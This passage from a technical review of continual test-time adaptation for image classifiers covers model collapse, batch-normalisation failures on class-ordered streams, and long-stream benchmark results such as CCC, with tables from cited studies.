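Hoang, Vo and Do derived a condition for this kind of collapse in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, the source of the formal definition in the previous section. To do so, they replaced the neural network with a classifier simple enough to analyse.

Each data point is a single number from one of two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, with means μ₀ and μ₁. The classifier stores an estimated mean and variance for each class and gives each new point the label of the class that makes it more likely. It starts with the correct values. After labelling a batch, it updates the stored mean of a class with the points that received that label:

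stored mean ← β × stored mean + (1 − β) × mean of the newly labelled points

The variance follows the same rule. This is the teacher's moving average again, applied to the class statistics.

Hoang and colleagues then introduced errors deliberately, by changing some correct "class 1" labels to "class 0". Let ε now stand for the share of points labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. The average of the points labelled 0 is then (1 − ε)μ₀ + εμ₁, which pulls the stored mean of class 0 towards class 1. If d is the remaining distance from that stored mean to μ₁, it shrinks at the next step when

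ε > 1 − d / |μ₀ − μ₁|

The right-hand side is the fraction of the way that the stored mean has already moved. It starts at zero, so any error rate above zero moves the mean. But if the error rate stays at 10%, the mean stops a tenth of the way along. The classifier collapses, labeling every point 0, only if the error rate keeps rising ahead of the mean until it reaches p₁, the proportion of the data that belongs to class 1.

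A steady rate of label errors therefore does limited damage in this model, and collapse requires errors that produce more errors. The smoothing factor doesn't appear in the condition for collapse, but it affects how fast the mean moves, which fits the finding that a slower teacher collapses later. With a fixed teacher, the labels wouldn't depend on the stored mean, so nothing would raise the error rate on unchanging data.

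Hoang and colleagues simulated two equally common classes with means of 0 and 2 and variances of 1, using β = 0.95. They fed in 6,000 points in batches of ten and flipped 10% of the correct class 1 labels at each step. The share of points labelled 0 rose until the two classes had merged into one, as the theory predicts, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. Without the flipped labels, the classifier stayed accurate.

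The theory gives a condition for collapse but doesn't show that a real method will meet it, because it assumes that the error rate rises. It also assumes that the mix of classes never changes. *R.I.P* (2024) adds that the theory leaves out random image augmentation, which most current continual TTA methods use.

### The same conditions, twenty times

To look for the same pattern in real networks, Hoang and colleagues designed a test in which the same conditions recur, as day and night do for a surveillance camera. The model adapts to the full sequence of corruptions 20 times in a row without being reset to its source weights. A method that handles a condition on the first pass should handle it at least as well on the twentieth.

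RoTTA, which trains on a small, class-balanced store of recent images with an EMA teacher, declined over repeated visits to the same corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, its error was 24.6% on the first visit, passed the frozen model's 43.5% on the seventh and reached 70.3% on the twentieth. On ImageNet-C, its error fell until the third visit, then rose to 99.6%. Shuffling the order of the corruptions on each visit did not prevent the decline. TRIBE, a more elaborate method that also keeps a copy of the source model, saw its error rise from 63.6% to 99.9% on ImageNet-C, where the frozen model's error was 82.0%. On CIFAR-100-C, CoTTA's error rose from 53.4% to 97.6%, compared with 46.5% for the frozen model.

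CoTTA had looked stable over ten rounds in its own repetition test, run by Wang, Fink and colleagues. Hoang and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of the images. In their test, images of the same class tend to arrive together, as they would on a real camera, whereas the earlier test mixed the classes evenly. Their results therefore reflect both the length of the run and the order of the images. But several EMA methods also collapsed when Sójka and colleagues repeated streams with mixed classes, so image order can't be the whole explanation.

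The collapsed RoTTA model labelled almost every animal "deer" and used "airplane" for vehicles. The classes that merged tended to have features that were already similar in the source model. This agrees with the mixture model, where neighbouring classes are easier to confuse and so give the feedback more errors to start from. In the delivery vehicle's classifier, pedestrians and cyclists would probably merge before pedestrians and vans.

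### What a fixed teacher gives up

The minimal experiment left out most components of existing methods, so Sójka and colleagues also tested a fixed teacher in four complete methods: AdaContrast, CoTTA, RoTTA and PETAL (a relative of CoTTA). They ran each on CCC and on four benchmarks repeated 20 times, with batch sizes of 10 and 64. To save computation, they reduced the number of altered copies of each image in CoTTA and PETAL from 32 to one, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C but didn't make it decline faster.

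With their original EMA teachers, the methods ended at least one percentage point below the frozen model in 21 of the 40 cases. With fixed teachers, this happened in three cases, all with batches of ten. The next table shows some of the accuracies, in percent, for batches of 64.

| Method | ImageNet-C ×20: EMA / fixed | CCC: EMA / fixed | Average of all five: EMA / fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 18.8 / 40.4 | 2.4 / 23.6 | 38.2 / 50.4 |
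| CoTTA | 52.8 / 35.4 | 8.3 / 26.3 | 42.7 / 45.1 |
| RoTTA | 13.2 / 32.9 | 1.1 / 21.7 | 38.1 / 46.1 |
| PETAL | 36.8 / 32.3 | 13.1 / 16.3 | 41.1 / 44.5 |

Recomputing the batch statistics without any learning averaged 46.4% on the same five streams. With a fixed teacher, only AdaContrast beat this. For the other three methods, fixing the teacher mostly just prevented harm. The effect of learning is easier to isolate in networks without batch normalisation. In a vision transformer on the repeated ImageNet-C stream, AdaContrast scored 33.9% with an EMA teacher and 43.5% with a fixed one, compared with 39.8% for the frozen model.

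The result also holds for semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. On a repeated image sequence that moves from clear daylight to night, the frozen model scored 58.4 on the standard measure of overlap between predicted and true regions. CoTTA scored 50.9 with its EMA teacher and 60.8 with a fixed teacher.

The harm is clearest for CoTTA on ImageNet-C, where fixing the teacher lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. When the teacher learns from the student, improvements can accumulate as well as errors, because a better student makes a better teacher, which supplies better labels. Fixing the teacher prevents both, so its pseudo-labels can never become better than the source weights allow, however much data arrives.

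A fixed teacher's predictions can still be better than the frozen model's, because the teacher's batch statistics follow the incoming data. When Sójka and colleagues also held those statistics at their source values, CoTTA's average over the four repeated benchmarks fell by 11.1 points, to below the frozen model's. The student can also outperform its teacher, as it did in nearly all of their tests at the default settings. They attribute this to training the two networks to agree on differently altered versions of the same image.

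They also tried a compromise, updating the teacher from the student during the first pass and then keeping it fixed. With this change, CoTTA recovered 9.6 of the 17.4 points it had lost on ImageNet-C, but on DomainNet, a set of clip art, paintings and sketches, it did 6.9 points worse than with a teacher fixed from the start. The best time to stop updating the teacher varies with the data, and a deployed device would have to choose it without labels.

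## Properties of the data stream that break adaptation

The order and mix of images in a stream can break adaptation within a single batch, before errors accumulate. In a network with batch normalisation, an unsuitable batch can do harm through the batch statistics, which affect only the current predictions, and through the weight update, which affects every later batch.

### Images ordered by class

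A data stream is temporally correlated when consecutive images tend to belong to the same class. For example, a vehicle's camera records mostly cars on a motorway, and pedestrians and cyclists only when the vehicle reaches a town.

Suppose one feature in the vehicle's classifier averages +1 for pedestrians and −1 for cyclists, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The classifier predicts "pedestrian" whenever the normalised feature is above zero. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. About 98% of the predictions are correct. In a batch of only pedestrians, the mean is +1. Normalisation moves the average pedestrian to zero, and half of the pedestrians are classified as cyclists. A batch of only cyclists produces the same distribution of normalised values, so the feature no longer separates the two classes.

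The next table gives the results for batches in between, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

| Pedestrians in the batch | Batch mean | Pedestrians correct | Cyclists correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 84% | 99.9% | 88% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 66% | over 99.9% | 69% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | – | 50% |

If the weather has not changed the feature, a frozen model with a stored mean of zero gets 98% in every row.

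Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, measured the effect by running the same methods on shuffled and class-ordered versions of the corruption benchmarks, in batches of 64. They also used KITTI driving sequences, converted to look rainy and kept in their natural order. The table shows the error in percent. The methods in the last two rows, LAME and NOTE, were designed for ordered streams.

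| Method | CIFAR-10-C: shuffled / ordered | ImageNet-C: shuffled / ordered | Driving in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 42.3 / 42.3 | 86.1 / 86.1 | 12.3 |
| Recomputed batch statistics, no learning | 21.6 / 73.4 | 76.0 / 96.9 | 35.4 |
| Tent | 18.8 / 76.4 | 76.0 / 96.9 | 39.6 |
| CoTTA | 17.8 / 75.5 | 71.5 / 97.0 | 35.4 |
| LAME | 44.1 / 36.2 | 86.3 / 82.7 | 11.3 |
| NOTE | 20.1 / 21.1 | 70.3 / 80.6 | 10.9 |

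Recomputing the statistics without any learning causes most of the increase in error, and Tent's weight updates add only three points on CIFAR-10-C and none on ImageNet-C. The driving result matters most for the delivery vehicle, because the order of the driving data came from real roads and the error still roughly tripled. Error rose less on wearable accelerometer data from people the model had not trained on, from 62.6% with the frozen model to 64.1% with Tent and 68.7% with CoTTA.

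Class order also damages the weights. In *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) explain this with a decision boundary between two classes. Entropy minimisation pushes the boundary away from the images in the current batch. After several batches of pedestrians, the boundary may have moved past the cyclists, so the model classifies the first cyclist as a pedestrian. Boudiaf and colleagues ran entropy minimisation on class-ordered batches at three learning rates. The model collapsed at two of them, and the entropy curves gave no practical way to identify which learning rates had caused the collapse.

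Better settings can prevent the failure, but only if the operator knows what kind of stream is coming. Boudiaf and colleagues tuned Tent for each of 12 scenarios and then ran it in the other 11. In the worst case, its accuracy was 66 points below the frozen model's. They then chose the settings with the best average over all 12 and tested them on seven new scenarios with five network architectures. Tent averaged 47.7% accuracy, compared with 56.9% for the frozen model. Tent also fell 2 points below the frozen model with one release of ResNet-50 weights and 25 points below with another, although both releases used the same architecture and standard supervised training.

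### Methods built for ordered streams

LAME, the method that Boudiaf and colleagues proposed, leaves the weights alone and corrects only the outputs. It starts from the frozen model's probability qᵢₖ that image i belongs to class k, and raises it if similar images in the batch have received the same class:

zᵢₖ ∝ qᵢₖ exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼₖ)

Here zᵢₖ is the corrected probability and wᵢⱼ measures how similar the features of images i and j are. LAME repeats the calculation until the values settle. Suppose the model gives an image 0.45 for "pedestrian" and 0.55 for "cyclist", and is certain that two similar images, each with w = 1, are pedestrians. One step of the formula raises "pedestrian" to 0.86. In an ordered stream, neighbouring images usually share a class, so the correction tends to be right. LAME averaged 60.7% in the test above, nearly four points better than the frozen model. On shuffled,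 balanced streams it doesn't noticeably improve accuracy and can slightly reduce it. It carries nothing over from one batch to the next, so it can't accumulate errors or learn from the stream.

NOTE changes the normalisation by comparing the stored statistics with those of each single image. If the image's mean is within four standard errors of the stored mean, NOTE uses the stored mean. Otherwise it shifts the stored mean towards the image's mean by the excess. For a feature with a stored mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and 64 positions in the image, one standard error is 1/√64 = 0.125, so the threshold is 0.5. An image with a mean of 0.8 then gets a corrected mean of 0.3, regardless of the other images in the stream. For its weight updates, NOTE uses a memory of 64 images, spread over time and balanced across the predicted classes.

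On the ordered CIFAR-10-C stream, the frozen model had an error of 42.3%. NOTE's new normalisation reduced this to 24.6% without any adaptation, and the full method reached 21.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the normalisation rather than from learning on the stream. Developers have to build this normalisation in during training, so NOTE can't help a model that is already in service. On rainy driving, NOTE's advantage over the frozen model was 1.4 points, which is smaller than the variation between runs.

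In *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, Yuan, Xie and Li (2023) ordered the test data by class while also changing the corruption, a combination that occurs on real roads. On CIFAR-100-C, NOTE's error rose from 45.7% on the first corruption to 98.2% on the fifteenth, while the frozen model averaged 46.4%. A method that copes with class order under a fixed corruption can still collapse when the corruption changes.

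Yuan and colleagues' method, RoTTA, normalises with a running average of the statistics, which moves 5% of the way towards the statistics of a class-balanced memory at each update. The memory drops old and uncertain images first. The student learns from an EMA teacher, and older images get less weight. RoTTA had the lowest average error of the methods tested, at 25.2% on CIFAR-10-C and 35.0% on CIFAR-100-C. Removing one part at a time raised the CIFAR-10-C error to 75.4% with per-batch statistics, 47.1% without the memory, and 78.2% with plain entropy minimisation in place of the teacher, all worse than the frozen model's 43.5%. The full method still collapsed when the same corruptions kept returning, as the previous section described, so these gains hold for one pass through 15 corruptions.

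### Skewed class frequencies

The classes in an ordered stream may balance out over a day, but at some sites they never do. If a clinic sees nine diseased patients for every healthy one, the 90% row of the first table applies to nearly every batch, and the classifier in that example would miss about a third of the diseased patients. A longer running average helps when the imbalance is temporary, but at this clinic it would converge on the skewed mean.

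Balancing the memory by predicted class addresses this, as long as the predictions are mostly right. Another remedy is to correct the predictions for the class frequencies. According to the survey *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), a method called ROID averages the model's predicted probabilities over the batch to get an estimate p̂ for each class, and smooths it:

p̄ = (p̂ + γ) / (1 + γN)

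where N is the number of classes and γ sets the strength of the smoothing. With two classes, γ = 1 and an average prediction of 0.9 and 0.1, the smoothed frequencies are 0.63 and 0.37. The weakness is that the estimate comes from the model itself. If a model has begun to answer "pedestrian" too often, its average prediction looks the same as that of an accurate model in a street full of pedestrians.

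### Several shifts in one batch

A server that adapts one model for a whole fleet may receive foggy and night-time images in the same batch. If fog adds 2 to the earlier feature and darkness subtracts 2, a batch of only foggy images has a mean of 2, and subtracting it restores the classes to +1 and −1. In an evenly mixed batch, the offsets cancel and the mean is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. Pedestrians in fog still average +3 and cyclists in fog +1, so the classifier labels nearly all of them pedestrians. It labels nearly everyone at night a cyclist, and about half of its answers are wrong even though the batch is balanced.

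Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* that each distribution needs its own mean and variance, and that shared ones suit none of the distributions well. This explains why Schneider and colleagues gained only 0.2 points from recomputing the statistics when they shuffled the corruptions together. A larger batch does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the shared mean more precise.

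### Small batches

The estimated mean is noisy when a batch has few images. For a feature with one value per image, the standard error of the mean over n images is the feature's standard deviation divided by √n. That is an eighth of the standard deviation for 64 images and half of it for four. Small batches are also unbalanced by chance. If two classes are equally common and arrive in random order, one in eight batches of four images will contain only one class.

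If the batch contains one image and a feature has one value per image, the mean equals that value, so the normalised feature is always zero. A convolutional feature has values at many positions in the image, so normalisation keeps the pattern across positions but sets the feature's average over each image to zero.

Gong et al. and Yuan et al. both found that larger batches reduced the error of most methods on class-ordered streams, since a larger batch usually contains more classes. But a vehicle would have to wait longer for each batch, and on a long motorway drive even a large batch may contain almost nothing but cars.

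### Normalisation layers that ignore the batch

Class order, skewed frequencies, mixed shifts and small batches distort statistics that the network computes across images. Layer and group normalisation avoid this by computing the mean and variance within a single image, over all its features or over groups of them, so the other images in the batch do not affect the normalised values.

Niu and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and a vision transformer with layer normalisation under mixed corruptions, small batches and shifting class frequencies. The networks with group and layer normalisation, which normalise each image separately, were more stable and failed less often. The networks also differ in architecture and training, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the normalisation layer, but the result is consistent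 with the arithmetic above.

Entropy minimisation can still fail with group normalisation. On shuffled images with Gaussian noise, Tent adapted the group-normalised ResNet-50 successfully at severity 3, but at severity 5 the network collapsed to predicting one class for every image. The size of the gradient jumped as the collapse began and then fell almost to zero, as expected once every prediction is fully confident. Niu and colleagues responded with SAR, which excludes high-entropy images from its updates and is designed to find weights that tolerate small changes.

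Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended SAR in *Adapt in the Wild* and looked for signs of collapse in the features. Correlations between features fell or stayed level while adaptation helped, and rose steeply when the model collapsed. Their method stores an average feature vector for each class and penalises both these correlations and any bias of the overall average towards one class. It was 21.9 points more accurate than SAR when a group-normalised ResNet-50 adapted continually to data with shifting class frequencies.

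Networks of this kind can adapt to one image at a time. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods this way in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, using ImageNet-C and a group-normalised ResNet-50. The table shows the average accuracy (%) of five of them. It also shows how often accuracy fell below 5% in 100 separate runs on fog, each with the images in a different random order.

| Method | One-off, shuffled | One-off, ordered by class | Continual, shuffled | Fog runs below 5% |
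|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1 | 24.9 | 1.3 | 100% |
| EATA | 38.2 | 30.8 | 27.3 | 0% |
| SAR | 35.9 | 35.9 | 12.7 | 0% |
| DeYO | 42.9 | 43.2 | 12.5 | 66% |
| OriTTA | 49.6 | 49.0 | 40.8 | 0% |

Without batch statistics, class order made little difference to four of the five methods. This supports the view that normalisation causes most of the problems with ordered streams, although SAR dropped 13 points on class-ordered data when Hwang and colleagues repeated the test on a vision transformer. Carrying updates from one corruption to the next did much more harm than class order.

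OriTTA, the paper's own method, computes a fixed target for each class from the source model before the stream begins. It then moves the features of selected images towards the target of their predicted class. It also stores one image per class, and returns to the source weights if the model assigns more than a quarter of these stored images to the same class. It still lost about nine points in continual use.

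The fog runs also show that a single successful test is weak evidence that a method is stable. ReCAP, another of the methods, collapsed in 33% of them, and its accuracy over all the runs averaged 39.2% with a standard deviation of 25.4 points. A method that collapses this often would still complete three runs in a row without collapsing about 30% of the time. OriTTA did much better, with no collapses in 100 runs, but its true collapse rate on fog could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

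### Inputs from no known class

The vehicle's classifier may also receive images that fit none of its known classes, such as a horse or a camera image too blurred to show anything. Softmax still divides a total probability of one among those classes. If the model gives the horse a probability of 0.7 for "cyclist", the entropy step raises that probability as it would for a real cyclist. The step can't strengthen the right answer here, as it might for an ordinary image, because the model has no class for horses.

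Unknown inputs also distort the batch statistics. If a quarter of the images in a batch are unknown and average +4 on a feature whose mean is otherwise zero, the batch mean becomes +1. In the example with pedestrians and cyclists, this would move the average pedestrian to the decision boundary. A frozen model would misclassify the horse too, but the mistake would not affect its predictions for other images. A memory balanced by predicted class protects only partly, because it stores the horse as a "cyclist".

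### Hostile inputs

When many users share one adapting model, anyone who can submit images can affect its predictions on other users' images. A misleading image can change predictions for other images in the same batch through the shared statistics, and for later images through the updated weights, whereas with a frozen model it would affect only its own prediction. Gong and colleagues warn that test-time adaptation therefore exposes a model to biased data and adversarial attacks.

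*Uncovering the Risk of Model Collapsing in Self-Supervised Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) describes an attack that exploits the reuse of incorrect predictions. The paper calls the attack surprisingly simple and reports that it can degrade a model silently. Changing the order of the data can also degrade a model, even if the images are unaltered. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, this raised Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C from 18.8% to 76.4%. The experiment required control of the whole stream, so it does not show what a few malicious inputs among many benign ones would do.

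Several of the methods above also limit an attacker's influence. Normalising each image separately prevents hostile images from affecting others through the batch statistics, but they can still affect predictions through the weight updates. A class-balanced memory limits how many images of one predicted class can enter an update, but an attacker who can influence the predictions can also influence the memory. LAME's corrections leave no lasting change. An operator can also keep a separate set of adapted weights for each user, so that hostile inputs harm only the sender. This takes little storage for Tent, which changes less than 1% of the parameters. However, each copy has fewer images to learn from and is more likely to receive them in small or unbalanced batches.

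## What long test streams show

Most of the evidence that adaptation fails in the long run comes from the 7.5-million-image streams of CCC, the benchmark that Press and colleagues built for *RDumb*.

### How CCC is built

Every CCC image has two ImageNet-C corruptions, one on top of the other. Press and colleagues divided the original five severity levels into steps of 0.25, from 0 to 5. A transition from zoom blur to snow, for example, starts with blur alone. At each step, the program either weakens the blur by 0.25 or strengthens the snow by 0.25, until only snow remains. The stream then moves from snow to a third corruption in the same way, and so on.

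Some routes from blur to snow are much harder for a classifier than others. To control for this, Press and colleagues measured a frozen ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet validation images under each combination of corruptions and severities, more than 463 million evaluated images in total. For each transition, the benchmark uses the route on which the ResNet-50's average accuracy is closest to a target: 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. If an adapting model gets worse during a run, it is therefore not simply because the images became harder.

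At each step the program draws 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 validation images, depending on the speed, then crops and flips them at random and corrupts them. There are 27 runs, one for each combination of three difficulties, three speeds and three random orders of corruptions. A transition on CCC-Medium takes 34 steps on average, so a run has about 220 transitions at the fastest speed and 44 at the slowest.

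The validation set has only 50,000 photographs, so each one appears about 150 times in a run, though with different crops and corruptions. The difficulty levels are specific to ResNet-50, and a stronger network will make fewer errors on the same stream.

### What a shorter stream hid

Earlier continual tests mostly used Concatenated ImageNet-C (CIN-C), which presents the 15 corruptions one after another at the highest severity. It has 750,000 images, a tenth of a CCC run. On CIN-C, ETA averaged 43.8% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model, and showed no sign of collapse. On CCC-Medium, which is roughly as difficult, ETA averaged 1.1%. CoTTA's accuracy was falling on CIN-C but was still above the frozen model's when the test ended, too early to show whether it would level off or keep falling. On CCC, CoTTA ended up below the frozen model at all three difficulty levels.

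The corruptions in CIN-C also vary widely in difficulty, so accuracy jumps whenever the corruption changes. These jumps can hide a slow decline and make the result depend on the order of the corruptions. SLR, which uses a loss similar to entropy, had an accuracy of 12.4% ± 7.7 points across ten orders.

### Accuracy without resets

The table gives the average accuracy (%) of a ResNet-50 on CCC in the 2023 tests, for methods that never reset the whole model.

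| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed batch statistics, no learning | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |

Tent also recomputes the batch statistics, so its weight updates account for the drop from 42.6% to 3.9% on CCC-Easy. Of these learning methods, only EATA beat recomputing the statistics alone, and it did so at every difficulty level.

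EATA's effect depended on the network. On CCC-Hard, it improved all six convolutional networks that Press and colleagues tried but made all three transformers worse. It lowered the accuracy of one transformer, ViT-B/16, from 22.0% to 8.6%. It also lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy on CCC-Medium, from 42.0% to 38.5%, but raised it on CIN-C, from 40.1% to 44.4%.

An adapted model can be more accurate than the frozen model and still be too inaccurate to use. On CCC-Hard, EATA was nearly six times as accurate as the frozen ResNet-50, but it still got 91% of the images wrong. CoTTA's "collapse" from 1.5% to 1.1% accuracy would make no practical difference. Comparing an adapted model with the frozen one shows whether adaptation does harm, but an operator deciding whether a delivery vehicle may keep driving also needs a minimum acceptable accuracy. No model in the table would come close to a reasonable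 minimum on CCC-Hard.

### Newer methods on the same streams

In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) tested older and newer methods on CCC alongside their own reset method. They ran every method in one code repository instead of copying published results. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) identifies such copying as a common problem in research on adapting vision-language models, which relate images to text.

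The next table shows average accuracy (%) on Easy / Medium / Hard. Lim and colleagues tried the transformer only with methods whose original papers reported transformer results.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 33.9 / 16.9 / 1.3 | 54.9 / 41.7 / 14.8 |
| ETA | 43.2 / 19.0 / 0.3 | 45.1 / 33.7 / 1.2 |
| EATA | 49.5 / 39.2 / 0.8 | – |
| CoTTA | 17.5 / 9.8 / 1.5 | – |
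| RoTTA | 2.3 / 1.8 / 0.7 | – |
| PeTTA | 36.9 / 22.6 / 6.0 | – |
| CMF | 49.3 / 40.6 / 0.9 | 61.5 / 51.5 / 1.8 |
| ROID | 49.9 / 40.5 / 12.5 | 60.9 / 52.2 / 14.3 |
| REM | – | 66.2 / 58.0 / 11.0 |
| C-MAE | – | 51.2 / 43.5 / 26.9 |

Hoang and colleagues proposed PeTTA for recurring conditions, and REM is Han and colleagues' ranked entropy minimisation. ROID repeatedly blends the adapted weights with the source weights. CMF extends this by letting the source copy change too. C-MAE uses an adaptive loss based on masked images.

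Methods have improved since 2023. On the ResNet-50, ROID beat the frozen model by 11 to 24 points at all three levels, and it also beat the 2023 figures for recomputed statistics. PeTTA stayed above the frozen model but below recomputed statistics, so its learning may have added nothing.

Good results on the easier levels did not predict good results on CCC-Hard. CMF and ROID were within a point of each other on Easy and Medium, but on Hard ROID reached 12.5% and CMF 0.9%. On the transformer, none of the five methods beat the frozen model at every level. C-MAE was the best of them on Hard but fell below the frozen model on Easy. ROID averaged 14.3% on Hard with a spread of 8.2 points across the nine runs, and REM averaged 11.0% with a spread of 9.9, so these averages probably combine successful runs with collapsed ones.

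### Two results for EATA

On CCC-Hard, EATA scored 8.7% in the 2023 tests and 0.8% in the 2026 tests. The first figure is well above the frozen model's and the second is below it. Part of the explanation may lie in how each implementation computes EATA's penalty on weight changes. The penalty is

β Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,source)²

where θᵢ is an adapted weight, Fᵢ estimates its importance from squared gradients, and β sets the overall strength.

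EATA's official code estimates Fᵢ from clean ImageNet images. Press and colleagues objected that a method meant to work without source data shouldn't have access to these images, so they used the first 2,000 images of the test stream instead. They also compared two values of β. The table shows their accuracies (%) alongside those of Lim and colleagues.

| EATA version | CIN-C | Easy | Medium | Hard |
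|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press and colleagues, β = 2000 | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Press and colleagues, β = 100 | 46.7 | 47.7 | 36.5 | 3.8 |
| Lim and colleagues | 47.8 | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |

Weakening the penalty in the 2023 code improved accuracy on CIN-C and CCC-Medium but reduced it on CCC-Hard. The 2026 results differ from the original ones in the same directions but by larger amounts, as one would expect if the penalty were even weaker. Using clean images could well weaken the penalty at the same β, because a model is usually confident about them, and confident predictions give small gradients and therefore a small Fᵢ.

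But this can't be the whole explanation, because ETA has no such penalty and its accuracy on CCC-Medium also differs, at 1.1% in 2023 and 19.0% in 2026. Some other difference between the implementations must also matter, but the cause is unconfirmed. Until someone runs both versions of EATA on the same stream and changes one component at a time, neither figure can be safely used to predict how EATA would behave on a hard stream.

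### Streams on which adaptation held up

Tent's run on 100 million CIFAR-10-C images, mentioned earlier, is the strongest evidence that a long stream does not by itself cause collapse. The stream was 13 times as long as a CCC run and repeated the corruptions at the highest severity, and Tent had no safeguard against collapse. Press and colleagues also tried a long version with gradual changes, but report only that accuracy stayed above chance.

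*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (August 2026) studied the same dataset in more detail, first adapting a fresh copy of the source model to each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average. On impulse noise at severity 5, the hardest condition, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 67.0%.

Each method tested did worse than the frozen model in six or seven of the 75 conditions. Nearly all of these were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the frozen model was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small, such as 1.1 points for Tent on the mildest brightness change. But a vehicle might spend most of its time in mild conditions, so adaptation could reduce accuracy in a larger share of its driving hours than of the benchmark's conditions.

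The study then ran a continual stream of 256 batches through six corruptions, with no resets, and found no collapse. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% on the first visit to 76.4% when the noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. Recomputed statistics alone, which carry nothing over between batches, scored 72.46% on both visits. This exact match suggests that the images were the same, so part of Tent's gain may come from having seen them before. EATA also remained stable, but this is weak evidence that its learning is stable, because its filter had rejected so many images that it hardly learned. Its average accuracy in the 75 conditions was within 0.1 points of recomputed statistics. The study lists as limitations its use of a single dataset and the length of its stream, which is less than 1/450 of a CCC run.

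The dataset's ten classes may have helped Tent, but they are not the only difference from CCC. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, the study's frozen model was still right 56.5% of the time, so most of the predictions that Tent strengthened at the start were correct, whereas on CCC-Hard nearly all of them are wrong. Having few classes also does not guarantee stability, since RoTTA collapsed on CIFAR-10-C when the images were ordered by class. Lim and colleagues even suggest that skewed predictions are easier to observe when there are fewer classes.

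The CCC levels show the effect of difficulty more clearly because they have the same number of classes and the same length. In the 2026 tests, ETA was nine points above the frozen ResNet-50 on Easy, two points above it on Medium and below it on Hard. The comparison is not perfect, since Easy uses four types of corruption and Hard uses 14.

A hard shift does not always cause collapse on a shorter stream. Lim and colleagues also repeated a sequence of four corruptions on which the frozen ResNet-50 scored 3.1%. ETA's accuracy on this sequence rose from 30.6% on the first visit to 35.8% on the twentieth, after 400,000 images. Collapse on CCC-Hard therefore probably depends on difficulty and length together, and perhaps also on its greater variety of corruptions.

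### Images without artificial corruption

Real weather and camera wear don't follow the formulas that generate ImageNet-C. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) included three datasets without added corruptions. ImageNetV2 is a re-collected test set on which Tent brought no improvement in the paper that introduced it. ImageNet-R and DomainNet-126 show familiar objects in other styles, such as drawings. The table gives the accuracy (%) of a ResNet-50 in batches of ten, using the settings that scored best against the test labels.

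| Model | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 58.7 | 36.2 | 54.7 |
| Tent | 58.9 | 38.9 | 52.2 |
| EATA | 58.9 | 43.1 | 54.4 |
| SAR | 58.9 | 41.9 | 52.8 |
| AdaContrast | 62.3 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| MEMO | 63.2 | 40.8 | 54.0 |

The gains are much smaller than on ImageNet-C, where Tent improved on the frozen model by 13 points in the same study. On DomainNet-126, only AdaContrast beat the frozen model, even though every method's settings were chosen using the true labels. Batches of ten put methods that recompute batch statistics at a disadvantage, so larger batches might give better results.

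Lim and colleagues tested methods on 109 DomainNet classes, cycling through four styles (clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches) 20 times. The frozen model scored 32.5%. ETA fell from 41.2% on the first visit to 34.2% on the last, and SAR fell from 40.9% to 33.1%. Both still scored slightly above the frozen model, but had lost most of their advantage. EATA stayed near 41% and ROID near 46%, while PALM, a method that adjusts its learning rates during use, ended at 1.4%. Declines on long streams therefore also occur without synthetic corruptions.

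The long-run evidence comes mostly from streams that researchers constructed from labelled images, because measuring accuracy on months of driving would require labelling a good part of the footage. None of these datasets is a continuous recording from a working camera. Press and colleagues noted in 2023 that existing video datasets consisted of clips lasting 10 to 20 seconds, and that the longest labelled datasets for test-time adaptation had hundreds of thousands of images.

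### Choosing settings without labels

Every method in these tables has settings, such as the learning rate, that must be chosen before deployment and can determine whether the model collapses. EATA, for example, ignores images whose entropy exceeds a threshold, normally 40% of the maximum. When Press and colleagues raised the threshold to 70%, EATA's accuracy fell almost to chance at all three CCC levels.

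Researchers often choose settings by checking accuracy on labelled test data, which a deployed device doesn't have. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), which examined ten algorithms, concludes that good settings are exceedingly difficult to choose without knowing the shift in advance. In the comparison of β values above, for example, β = 100 did best on a short stream of held-out corruptions, at 47.1% compared with 44.0% for β = 2000. Press and colleagues kept 2000 because it did better on CCC. An operator with only the short stream would therefore probably not have obtained EATA's 8.7% on CCC-Hard.

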